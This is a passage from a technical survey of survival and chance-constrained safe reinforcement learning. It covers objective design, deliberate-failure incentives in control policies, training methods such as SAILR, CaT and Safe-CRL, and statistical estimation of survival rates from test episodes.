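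The stakes are higher in their fishery example, because a stock that falls below 13 units almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The policy sets the fishing effort over 100 time steps and must keep the stock above that level throughout with a probability of 75%. When the stock is already at high risk, the optimal policy fishes for whatever is left. The policy with a penalty for every step in violation avoids a collapse for most of the period, then fishes the stock to collapse near the end, when few steps remain to be penalised. The optimal policy catches more fish, 130.1 units against 121.7, but neither policy is a sensible way to manage a fishery.

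A penalty for every violation step can also favour the policy that fails more often, because policies can rank differently on cumulative cost and survival. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because if two policies have equal operating costs, a penalty of any size favours the one with fewer expected violation steps.

Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate failure makes their optimal policies "controversial" for many applications. They consider the formulation suitable for tasks that reset after each episode and repeat indefinitely, and in which the constraint no longer matters after the first violation. A warehouse robot that drops a parcel might fit this description, but a fishery does not, because the next season starts with whatever stock is left.

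Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The system starts in a safe state and can choose one of two actions:

- Doing nothing costs 0 and always leads to the unsafe state.
- Trying costs 1 and leads to a safe state half of the time and to the unsafe state otherwise.

The required survival probability is 0.25. A policy that always tries survives with probability 0.5, at an average cost of 1. The optimal policy tries half of the time, which lowers its survival probability to exactly 0.25 and its average cost to 0.5. Three-quarters of its episodes fail, and in two-thirds of those it never tried. A successful episode has a cost of 1 under either policy, so the deliberate failures don't reduce the cost of succeeding.

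With more time steps, deliberate failures can even raise the operating cost of successful runs. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that has to reach a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe region, using as little drive effort as possible. Random disturbances push it off course, and it has to succeed with a probability of at least 0.6. Under the standard optimal policy, the robot sometimes gives up on the delivery, at very little operating cost, and otherwise takes a long but safe route. Over 1,000 simulated runs, its successful deliveries had an average operating cost of 21.8. A policy that minimised only the operating cost of successful deliveries averaged 19.7, about 10% less.

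Both policies are allowed to fail in up to 40% of runs. The standard policy never attempts some deliveries, and these count as failures that use up much of its allowance, so it has to be careful on the rest. The alternative policy attempts the deliveries and takes more risk along the way to follow a more efficient route.

### Counting only the successful runs

The alternative policy comes from a change to the objective. Schmid and colleagues give every possible trajectory $h$ a weight $w(h)$ between 0 and 1 and optimise the weights together with the policy. If $L(h)$ is the total operating cost of the trajectory, the problem becomes

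$$\min_{\pi,w}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[w(h)L(h)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[w(h)\,\mathbb{1}\{h\text{ is safe}\}\bigr]\ge\alpha.$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard problem. Other weights can exclude the cost of a failed run from the total, so that a failed run with a low cost no longer improves the score.

The best weights follow from the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

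$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[w(h)\,(L(h)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{h\text{ is safe}\})\bigr]+\lambda\alpha.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, each trajectory should have a weight of 1 if the expression in the inner brackets is negative and 0 if it is positive. A failed run has a non-negative cost and earns no reward for safety, so its weight can be 0. A safe run has a weight of 1 only if it costs less than $\lambda$. (One equation in the paper gives this cut-off as $\lambda(1-\alpha)$, but the constrained problem that the paper solves implies $\lambda$.) With these weights, the policy maximises

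$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{h\text{ is safe}\}\,\max(0,\lambda-L(h))\bigr].$$

Under a survival constraint, the agent is like a delivery company that earns a fee of $\lambda$ for each successful delivery and pays operating costs only for those deliveries. With a fee of 20, a successful run that costs 15 is worth 5. Crashing and refusing to set off are both worth 0, so giving up has no advantage over trying and failing.

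Dynamic programming must now track a run's accumulated operating cost as well as whether the run has failed. Schmid and colleagues add this cost to the state, and add a final imaginary step at which the algorithm chooses the weight. They prove that, under certain continuity conditions, an optimal policy exists that needs no further information. These additions make the calculation much larger, and their grid of 50 by 50 positions needed 225 cost levels for each position.

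The two objectives were compared in four more simulated environments, again with a required success probability of 0.6. The table gives average operating costs for policies computed by dynamic programming.

| Environment | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new objective | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
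| Simple-Slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Under the standard objective, failed runs have a cost below 1 because the robot mostly stays near its starting point. Their cost is several times higher under the new objective, since the robot is on its way to the target when it fails. The new objective lowers the cost of successful runs by amounts ranging from 1% in the simplest environment to 24% in the one with scattered obstacles. The average cost over all runs still rises in every environment, by 1% to 27%.

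In another environment, the robot can reach its target through a narrow slit or by a longer, safer route. Under the standard objective, lowering the required success probability didn't reduce the average cost of successful runs, because it only made more robots stay at the start. Under the new objective, accepting more risk reduced that cost from 17.0 when 96% of runs succeeded to 12.4 when 46% did and the robot used the slit.

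### Where the new objective fits

The cut-off at $\lambda$ means that the new objective also ignores some successful runs, but a simpler rule that counted every safe run and no failed ones would create a new reason to fail. Suppose 80 out of 100 runs succeed, of which 60 cost 10 each and 20 cost 30 each because of bad luck. Under the simpler rule, the total cost is 1,200. If the robot deliberately crashed in the 20 high-cost runs, the total would fall to 600, and the success rate would still be 60%. With the cut-off, the high-cost runs can have a weight of 0 whether they succeed or not, so crashing would not reduce the total.

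The objective also doesn't reward the robot for finishing those runs safely. The true survival probability can't fall below $\alpha$, because the weighted runs alone have to reach $\alpha$, but the objective doesn't determine how far above $\alpha$ it is. In the one-step example, always trying and trying half of the time are equally good, because always trying survives with probability 0.5, half of which counts towards the constraint, and trying half of the time survives with probability 0.25, all of which counts.

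Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of several tied policies. But as written, it maximises the weighted survival probability, which is 0.25 for both policies here, so it can't separate them. Maximising the unweighted probability would separate them. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity in problems with more time steps, where random disturbances make exact ties unlikely.

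In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch took a stricter approach to a similar problem. His method first finds the policies with the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one whose successful paths have the lowest average cost. This rules out deliberate failure, but it also prevents the method from accepting a slightly lower probability of success in exchange for a much lower cost. The method would require a detour that doubled the cost if it raised the probability of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

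Ignoring failed runs is more natural when the objective is a positive return, because a failed run then loses its reward. *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (2019) studies an objective of this kind, the "partial expectation", which counts what an agent accumulates only if it reaches its goal. The best policy balances reaching the goal often against collecting a lot on the way. An adjustable bias that rewards or penalises reaching the goal shifts this balance much as $\lambda$ does.

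Whether to ignore the cost of failed runs depends on whether a failure can be undone. Schmid and colleagues use the example of an airline that wants to save fuel. The fuel a plane used before it crashed is irrelevant, and no airline would accept a crash to save fuel. But in a building that should stay at 23°C in summer, a period at 26°C is a minor, reversible breach, and allowing some breaches to save energy can be reasonable.

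The new objective would be a poor fit for the building. If an episode is one day, a single warm hour would remove that day's energy bill from the total, and the controller would have no reason to save energy or restore comfort for the rest of the day. Under the standard objective, it would still have a reason to save energy, but not to prevent further discomfort. If every warm hour matters, a limit on cumulative cost is a better choice than either objective.

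### How much return a stricter constraint gives up

Wachi and colleagues note that most earlier work on joint chance constraints relies on approximations or extra assumptions because the exact problem is hard to solve. One such approximation is the average constraint from Chen and colleagues, which guarantees a survival probability of $1-\delta$ by limiting the expected share of unsafe steps to $\delta/(T+1)$. Their Theorem 1 bounds how much return this extra caution can cost:

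$$\hat P^\star \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

$P^\star$ is the highest return any policy can achieve under the survival constraint, and $\hat P^\star$ is the highest under the average constraint. The average constraint's multiplier, $\hat\lambda^\star$, measures how quickly the best return rises as that constraint loosens. The last term is therefore the most return an agent could lose by using the average constraint.

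The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the average constraint also meets the survival constraint. To prove the right-hand inequality, Chen and colleagues introduce a looser average constraint, which allows a share $\delta$ of steps to be unsafe. Any policy that survives with probability $1-\delta$ meets it, since at most a share $\delta$ of its episodes contain any unsafe steps. The best return under the looser constraint is therefore at least $P^\star$. Loosening the average constraint this way raises the permitted share of unsafe steps by $\delta T/(T+1)$, and each unit of increase can add at most $\hat\lambda^\star$ to the return.

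The proof assumes that the agent can represent every possible policy. A neural network adds an approximation error, which a large enough network can make as small as desired.

The bound can be far larger than the actual loss. Suppose a robot can add 10 to its return by taking a shortcut through a hazard, and it faces no other risk. Each episode has 1,000 states, and 5% of episodes may fail. Under the survival constraint, the robot takes the shortcut in 5% of episodes, which adds 0.5 to its average return. Under the average constraint, it is allowed only 0.05 unsafe steps per episode on average, so how often it can take the shortcut depends on how long it spends in the hazard.

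| Steps in the hazard per shortcut | Episodes with the shortcut under the average constraint | Actual loss of return | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 499.5 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

The bound is exact when a failed episode is unsafe from start to finish, and loosest when each failure lasts a single step. When failures are brief, the average constraint reduces return only slightly or not at all, but $\hat\lambda^\star$ is large because a small increase in the permitted share of unsafe steps allows many more shortcuts.

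All the lost return in this example comes from deliberate failures, so a designer might be glad to lose it. When each shortcut takes 50 steps, the average constraint reduces these failures from 5% of episodes to 0.1%. It doesn't remove the incentive to fail on purpose, but it limits long failures much more strictly.

Chen and colleagues note that the two constraints become equivalent when $\delta$ is 0, which suggests that the gap should shrink as the safety requirement becomes stricter. However, $\hat\lambda^\star$ also depends on $\delta$ and can grow as the constraint becomes harder to meet. In their simulations of a robot moving among five obstacles, the bound shrank as survival rose. It didn't shrink noticeably in a second task, which had a single obstacle, longer episodes and a less flexible type of policy. They attribute this to the policy, which made the safety requirement harder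 to meet and so needed a larger multiplier.

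## How algorithms are trained to survive

Schmid and colleagues compute their policies by dynamic programming, which needs a full model of how the system responds to each action. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such model and has to improve its policy from recorded episodes. Survival is hard to learn from these because each episode shows only whether the agent survived, and that may depend on any of a thousand actions. Most training methods therefore replace strict survival with a related quantity that gives more frequent feedback.

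### Charging for failure once

The simplest method uses an ordinary CMDP algorithm. Wagener and colleagues use the absorbing failure state described earlier, with its one-off cost of 1, so limiting expected discounted cost to $\delta$ requires a discounted survival of at least $1-\delta$. The two constraints match because an agent that fails at step $D$ has a discounted cost of $\gamma^D$, which is also the probability that the random clock behind discounted survival is still running at that step.

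The method assumes that a failed agent can never return to safety and earns no further reward. This assumption fits a crashed drone but not a room that is briefly too cold. The method also does little for safety during training, since many CMDP algorithms produce a safe policy only at the end.

Wagener and colleagues make training safer by adding a backup policy that is reasonably safe from the starting state. Their algorithm, SAILR, estimates how much the agent's chosen action would raise the risk of failure, compared with letting the backup policy act immediately. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over. The learner treats the takeover as the end of the episode, with a penalty of 1, so any unconstrained algorithm can train the agent.

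If that algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on the altered task, the learned policy's discounted failure probability exceeds the backup policy's by at most $\varepsilon$, even without interventions. The guarantee on return is weaker. The learned policy's return may fall short of a better policy's by up to $\varepsilon$ plus $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the backup policy would have interrupted the better policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, while the return can't exceed 100 with rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative if the backup policy would interrupt the better policy in half of its episodes.

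### Critics that predict failure

A critic is a network that predicts what will follow an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to predict the probability of failure, $Q_C(s,a)$, using only a signal that marks each failure and ends the episode. The method doesn't need a backup policy.

An ordinary critic may underestimate the risk of actions that are rare in the recorded data, and the policy would then learn to prefer them. To prevent this, the training objective pushes the estimated risk, $Q_C$, up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the data. The two effects cancel when the policy's choices match the data, but $Q_C$ goes up for an action that the policy favours and that is rare in the data.

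The critic affects behaviour in two ways. During an episode, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if $Q_C$ is at most

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat V_C$ is the recent failure rate. With $\chi=0.1$, a recent rate of 0.05 and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is 0.0005. If no action passes after 100 draws, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The critic also supplies the cost estimate for a Lagrangian policy update inside a trust region.

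Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

$$\chi+K\epsilon_C+\zeta-\Delta/(1-\gamma).$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected risk from following the new policy for one step, $K$ is the factor from CPO's bound (about 1,400 at common settings), $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the recent failure rate, and $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates risk. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is useful only if $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the overestimate is large enough to offset it.

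The method's stated target is strict survival over an episode, but its critic learns with a discount factor, which gives late failures less weight. The method also can't prevent all failures during training. As Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out, an agent that learns about failure only from a failure signal has to fail a few times.

### Following the gradient of survival

Chen and colleagues train directly for strict survival over a fixed horizon. Let $G$ be 1 if every state in an episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the average of $G$ is the survival probability. Changing the network's parameters $\theta$ changes only the probabilities of the agent's actions, and not how the environment responds to them. If the starting state is safe, the gradient of survival is therefore

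$$\nabla_\theta S(T)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\,G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the parameters that would make the action at step $t$ more likely. After an episode with no violation, the algorithm makes every action in that episode more likely. After an episode with a violation, it makes no safety-related change.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If a policy survives 1% of its episodes, the other 99% give the algorithm no information about safety. In the successful episodes, the algorithm reinforces a risky action that happened to turn out well just as strongly as a careful one. When maximising return, an algorithm can reduce this noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it, but survival is a product over the whole episode, so safe behaviour after a violation does not count. Chen and Paternain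 (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that the noise slows learning on long tasks and sometimes prevents it.

A second version of the gradient replaces the actual outcome of the episode with a prediction:

$$\nabla_\theta S(T)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}G_{0:t}\,P_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

$G_{0:t}$ is 1 if no violation has occurred up to step $t$, and $P_t$ is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode after action $a_t$. An episode that fails at step 500 now provides information about the actions before the failure. When the two-state robot from earlier is beside the hazard with five steps left, an action that takes it to open floor has a weight of 0.932, and one that keeps it beside the hazard has a weight of 0.692, whatever happens later in that episode.

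The agent has to learn $P_t$ with a critic, and errors in the critic distort the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that the weights vary less in this version, but they leave the $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ terms out of the proof. They present the claim that the full gradient has lower variance as an intuition.

To reach a required survival of $1-\delta$, the algorithm adds $\lambda$ times this gradient to the ordinary gradient of return and adjusts $\lambda$ after each episode:

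$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda-\eta_\lambda\,(G-(1-\delta))\bigr).$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and step size $\eta_\lambda$, a failed episode raises $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta_\lambda$ and a safe one lowers it by $0.05\eta_\lambda$, so the changes balance when one episode in 20 fails. The theoretical results cover averages over all of training, so individual policies may be less safe. They also assume that the agent nearly optimises its policy for each value of $\lambda$, but in the experiments it takes a single gradient step.

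Chen and Paternain reduce the noise by adding a bonus of $\lambda$ to the reward at each step where the last $N+1$ states were all safe. The agent loses one bonus for a single unsafe step when $N=0$, and up to 100 when $N=99$. When $N=T$, the only bonus comes on the last step, and only if the whole episode was safe, which is strict survival again. Shorter windows give more frequent feedback, which the agent can learn from with standard low-variance methods.

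They also prove that a policy survives with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the expected number of windows with a violation is at most $\delta$. This condition can be stricter for windows of intermediate length than for the shortest or longest windows. Suppose $\delta=0.05$ and every failure is a single unsafe step in the middle of an episode. The condition allows such a failure in one episode out of 20 when $N=0$ or $N=T$, but in only one out of 2,000 when $N=99$, because each unsafe step then falls in 100 windows. The algorithm avoids this problem by adjusting $\lambda$ according to whether whole episodes were safe.

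These methods need a fixed horizon. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) calls it an open challenge to find a policy for an unlimited horizon without conservative approximations. Discounted survival is easier to handle because it fits the recursion that most reinforcement learning algorithms use.

### Violations that cost future reward

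Ending an episode at a violation discourages violations when the agent earns positive rewards, but it teaches the agent little about how to recover. In a region where every action violates the constraint, every action scores zero, so the agent can't learn which one leads out of it.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", use partial terminations instead. They trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on joint torques, contact forces and other quantities, and found that full termination did not scale to such a system. Apart from a constant factor, their method maximises

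$$J_\alpha(r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Bigl(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\alpha_k\Bigr)r_t\right],$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the continuation probability at step $k$, as in soft survival. A violation reduces the reward at that step and all later rewards, but the simulation doesn't reset. In CaT, the continuation probability is

$$\alpha=1-\max_i\;p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}}\right),$$

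where $c_i$ is the size of the violation of constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent violation, and $p_i$ is the highest termination probability for that constraint. For collisions and excessive foot forces, $p_i$ is 1. For the other constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which leaves room to explore early on.

The change to a standard algorithm such as PPO takes a few lines of code. The program multiplies each reward by $\alpha$ and replaces the yes-or-no termination flag with the termination probability $1-\alpha$. (One sentence in the paper has the rewards multiplied by the termination probability, but the algorithm and the objective both use $\alpha$.)

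CaT trains for a discounted form of soft survival whose definition changes over time. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton-metre and $p_i$ is 0.25. If the largest recent violation is 10 newton-metres, the termination probability is 2.5%. Once the robot has improved and the largest recent violation is 2 newton-metres, the same 1 newton-metre excess gives a termination probability of 12.5%. This keeps the training signal strong as violations become smaller, but it makes survival figures from different stages of training incomparable. The designer also can't specify a required survival probability. Chane-Sane and colleagues start from a limit on the discounted share of steps in violation, but that limit doesn't appear in the objective they train on.

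### Why a constant reward pays for survival

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, identifies a constrained problem that this kind of training solves. The agent maximises the reward at a random stopping time, counting it only if the modelled process has survived until then. Soft, discounted survival, $\bar S$, must be at least $\rho$.

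The value of an action then follows the usual recursion, with the reward changed to $\alpha r$ and the discount factor to $\gamma\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a)=\alpha r(s,a)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')].$$

With $\alpha=e^{-\lambda c}$ and $\lambda=0.2$, a violation of size 1 reduces all the reward the agent would have earned from that step on by about 18%. If the agent violates several constraints at once, the sizes of the violations add up in the exponent, whereas CaT uses only the worst violation.

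To see what a constant reward does, add $\eta$ to the reward at every step. The objective $J_\alpha$ is a weighted sum of rewards, so

$$J_\alpha(r+\eta)=J_\alpha(r)+\eta\,J_\alpha(1).$$

$J_\alpha(1)$ is the discounted sum of the probabilities of surviving through each step, which equals $\bar S/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)J_\alpha(r+\eta)=(1-\gamma)J_\alpha(r)+\eta\,\bar S.$$

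The right-hand side is the Lagrangian of the constrained problem with multiplier $\eta$, apart from a constant $-\eta\rho$. Adding $\eta$ to every reward is therefore the same as adding $\eta$ times the survival probability to the objective.

In ordinary discounted learning without termination, a constant reward has no such effect, because it adds $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's return and leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose a fast policy earns 1 per step and continues with probability 0.99 at each step, while a slow one earns 0.5 and continues with probability 0.999. The results below use $\gamma=0.99$.

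| Policy | Survival $\bar S$ | Scaled objective, $\eta=0$ | Scaled objective, $\eta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Slow | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The slow policy becomes the better one once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.10.

The same identity explains why some tasks need no multiplier. In their walking experiments, Milosevic and colleagues use a reward of $1-f$, where $f$ is muscle effort on a scale from 0 to 1. The objective is then

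$$(1-\gamma)J_\alpha(1-f)=\bar S-(1-\gamma)J_\alpha(f).$$

The constant 1 rewards survival even when $\eta=0$. Leaving it out would reverse the incentive. A walker with a steady effort of 0.1 and no violations would have a scaled objective of $-0.1$, and it could raise this almost to zero by committing a huge violation at once, because no effort is counted after the process ends. With the constant included, the walker scores 0.9 if it commits no violations and about 0 if it commits the huge one at once. CaT assumes non-negative rewards for the same reason. On Safety-Gymnasium, where rewards can be negative, Milosevic and colleagues add 0.1 to every reward during training.

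Unlike the standard survival constraint, this objective gives a robot a reason to avoid further violations after it has failed. With soft continuation, an earlier violation multiplies all later rewards by the same factor, so it doesn't change which action is best. The robot at the second of two hazards makes the same choice whether or not it drove through the first. It may still commit a violation if the immediate reward is large enough.

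A fixed $\eta$ sets how much weight the agent gives to survival but doesn't guarantee any particular level of it. To reach a required level $\rho$, the agent could train a second critic on a reward of 1 at every step, use it to estimate $\bar S$, and raise $\eta$ whenever the estimate is below $\rho$. One such critic is enough for any number of constraints, because they all affect the same continuation probability. Milosevic and colleagues leave a full test of this method to future work. On the walker with 22 muscles, their survival critic estimated $\bar S$ at 0.60, while the value measured in test episodes was 0.69. An agent relying on that estimate would have given up more reward than necessary.

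The agent stores the original rewards and violations and recalculates $\alpha$ for each update, so it can reuse old data. This allows $\lambda$ to start at 0 and increase during early training, so the agent can learn the task first. Each increase also changes the definition of survival, so raising $\lambda$ isn't a way of enforcing a fixed constraint.

### What happens after the imaginary end

The learning algorithms in these experiments also penalise a policy for differing from a reference policy, which makes learning more stable or keeps the agent exploring. The penalty at each step is $\kappa\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\kappa$ sets the strength. The average penalty is never negative, because it equals $\kappa$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Since the robot keeps moving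 after the modelled process ends, the designer must decide whether this penalty still applies to its later actions.

Milosevic and colleagues derive two versions, which differ only in the weights $v_t$:

$$J_\alpha(r)-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge0}v_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\right].$$

In the absorbing-state version, there are no decisions after the process ends, so $v_t=\gamma^t\prod_{k<t}\alpha_k$. Rewards and penalties shrink together. The resulting algorithm, AS-SAC, is a variant of soft actor-critic. In the virtual-termination version, only the rewards end. The controller keeps acting and incurring penalties, so $v_t=\gamma^t$. This version is used in VT-MPO, which is based on maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). Its critic estimates only the surviving reward. For each state, VT-MPO samples several actions, gives more weight to those with higher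 estimated value, and moves the policy towards them while limiting how far the policy can change in one update.

A side effect of the absorbing-state version is that an agent can avoid future penalties by ending the process early, because the penalty is never negative. Milosevic and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 0.4 and continues the process, and the other gives no reward and ends it. With a uniformly random reference policy, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=1$, the best policy continues only 71% of the time.

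Standard soft actor-critic drops the constant part of the penalty, here $\log 2$ per decision, because in ordinary discounted learning it is the same for every policy. In AS-SAC, the constant works like a fixed negative reward and makes survival less attractive. Without it, the best policy in the example continues 98% of the time. Milosevic and colleagues keep the constant because their derivation requires it, and they treat versions without it as incorrect. The example gives a designer who cares mainly about survival a reason to increase $\eta$ or to choose virtual termination, where ending the process doesn't avoid any penalties.

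Both algorithms train for soft, discounted survival, or for strict discounted survival if every violation ends the process. Neither forbids any action or guarantees that cumulative cost stays within a limit. Milosevic and colleagues recommend supplementing or replacing them with a separate safety mechanism when an agent must never take certain actions.

### Restoring lost survival in goal-reaching

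Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach goals without a hand-written reward. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm samples a delay from the same geometric distribution as discounting and uses the position the agent reached after that delay, in the same episode, as a positive example. Positions from elsewhere in the data are negative examples. A critic learns to tell the two apart, and its score measures how strongly an action is associated with reaching a given goal. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for its given goal.

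Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, show that this method overrates dangerous actions when failures end episodes. The quantity the agent should maximise is the probability of being at the goal $g$ after the random delay without having failed:

$$\mu(g|s,a)=\sum_{h\ge1}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}\Pr(\text{at } g \text{ after } h \text{ steps, no failure by then}).$$

The sum of these probabilities over all possible positions is the survival mass $Z(s,a)$, which is the discounted survival from that state and action. If failure is possible, $Z$ is less than 1.

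The standard method picks positive examples only from the steps before the failure, and it always picks one, even when few steps remain. It therefore gives an episode with $L$ safe steps left a total weight of 1, when the weight should be $1-\gamma^L$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this overweights an episode that fails after 10 steps by a factor of more than 10, and one that lasts another 500 steps by less than 1%.

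Suppose one action leads to 500 safe steps and another to a fall after 10, and in both cases half of the positive examples are at the goal. The standard method rates both actions at 0.5, but the correct values are about 0.50 and 0.05, respectively. Early in training most episodes end in failure, so the agent can keep reinforcing the behaviour that caused the failure. It may also learn to rush to a goal and fall over on arrival.

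Safe-CRL, the method by Li and colleagues, makes two corrections. The first multiplies each example's loss in the critic's training by $1-\gamma^L$. If the same action led to 10 safe steps in half of the recorded episodes and 500 in the other half, the standard method gives the two groups equal influence. The correction gives the short episodes about 9% and the long ones 91%.

This corrects how the critic compares goals, but not how it compares actions. The critic still learns a probability distribution over goals that adds up to 1 for every action, so it learns $\mu/Z$ instead of $\mu$. The second correction adds the missing factor when the policy chooses an action:

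$$\log\frac{\mu(g|s,a)}{Z(s,a)}+\log Z(s,a)=\log\mu(g|s,a).$$

A small extra network estimates $Z$. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm draws a random delay and labels the example 1 if the agent survived past that delay and 0 if it failed first. The network's best prediction is the average label, which is $Z$. In tests of each correction alone, the second accounted for most of the improvement.

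Safe-CRL trains an agent for both reaching the goal and discounted survival, without setting a minimum for either. Because $\mu$ is a product, an action with half the survival mass scores the same if the agent is twice as likely to be at the goal when it survives. Li and colleagues found that giving $\log Z$ a larger weight generally lengthened survival, but they keep the weight at 1 because the derivation requires it. The method works only if failures end the episode, so it doesn't cover a robot that can drive through a hazard and continue.

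The estimate of $Z$ can also be too high near the time limit. If the random delay extends beyond the end of an episode that didn't fail, the algorithm counts the agent as having survived. For an action taken 50 steps before the limit, about 60% of delays extend that far at $\gamma=0.99$, so these labels would be 1 even if the robot was about to fall. The recorded data also come from many earlier policies, so $Z$ describes that mixture and may be quite different from the current policy's survival probability.

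## Estimating survival from test episodes

Most of these training methods target a substitute for strict survival, so the finished policy still needs to be tested. The simplest test is to freeze the policy, run it for $n$ episodes with random starting states, and count the number $k$ that contain a violation. The estimated survival probability is $1-k/n$.

### Counting failed episodes

Suppose a policy fails in 5 out of 100 episodes, which gives an estimated survival probability of 0.95. Another 100 episodes might produce 3 failures or 8. If the episodes are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures in $n$ episodes follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the survival estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $n = 100$ and $p$ estimated as 0.05, the standard error is about 0.022. Halving it takes four times as many episodes.

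A common shortcut is to add and subtract two standard errors from the estimate, but this works badly when there are few failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point at a survival probability of 1. The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. For 5 failures in 100 episodes, the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure probability is the value at which 5 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the value at which 5 or more would. The corresponding interval for survival runs from 0.887 to 0.984. For 50 failures in 1,000 episodes, it runs from 0.935 to 0.963.

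When no episode fails, the upper bound has a simple form. A policy with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ episodes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. A policy with 500 clean episodes could therefore still fail in 0.6% of episodes. Showing 99.9% survival at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 episodes if none fail, or about 4,740 if one fails. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 clean episodes in a row, even from a policy that fails too often.

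*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) used CaT's partial terminations to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. The policy was tested in 5,000 episodes of 10 seconds, or 500 steps each, and none contained a hard violation. The paper defines a hard violation as a tilt of more than 90 degrees, contact with any part of the robot other than its feet, or too strong an impact on a foot. By the rule above, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, so survival over 10 seconds is at least 0.9994 with 95% confidence.

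That bound covers only hard violations on easy rough terrain, the terrain used in the test. The robot also had a soft speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, which it exceeded 11.6% of the time on average. At least 11.6% of episodes must therefore have included some speeding. If speeding counted as a violation, survival would be at most 0.88.

### Episodes that stop early

All the lunar episodes ran for the full 10 seconds, so each had a clear outcome at that horizon. In other tests, episodes stop at different times, for example because a battery runs low. An episode that stops at step 300 without a violation shows that the robot survived 300 steps, but not whether it would have survived 1,000. Statisticians call such an episode right-censored.

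Suppose ten episodes end as follows. Three fail, at steps 100, 400 and 800. Two stop without a violation at step 300 and two more at step 600. The last three reach step 1,000. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates survival from the episodes still running at each failure:

| Step | Episodes still running | Failures | Share that survive the step | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
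| 400 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.58 |

The estimated probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.58. Counting the four stopped episodes as successes would give 0.70, which is too high because some of them might have failed later. Leaving them out would give 0.50, which is too low because it ignores the steps they survived. The uncertainty is large with so few episodes, and Greenwood's formula, the usual one for a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a standard error of 0.20.

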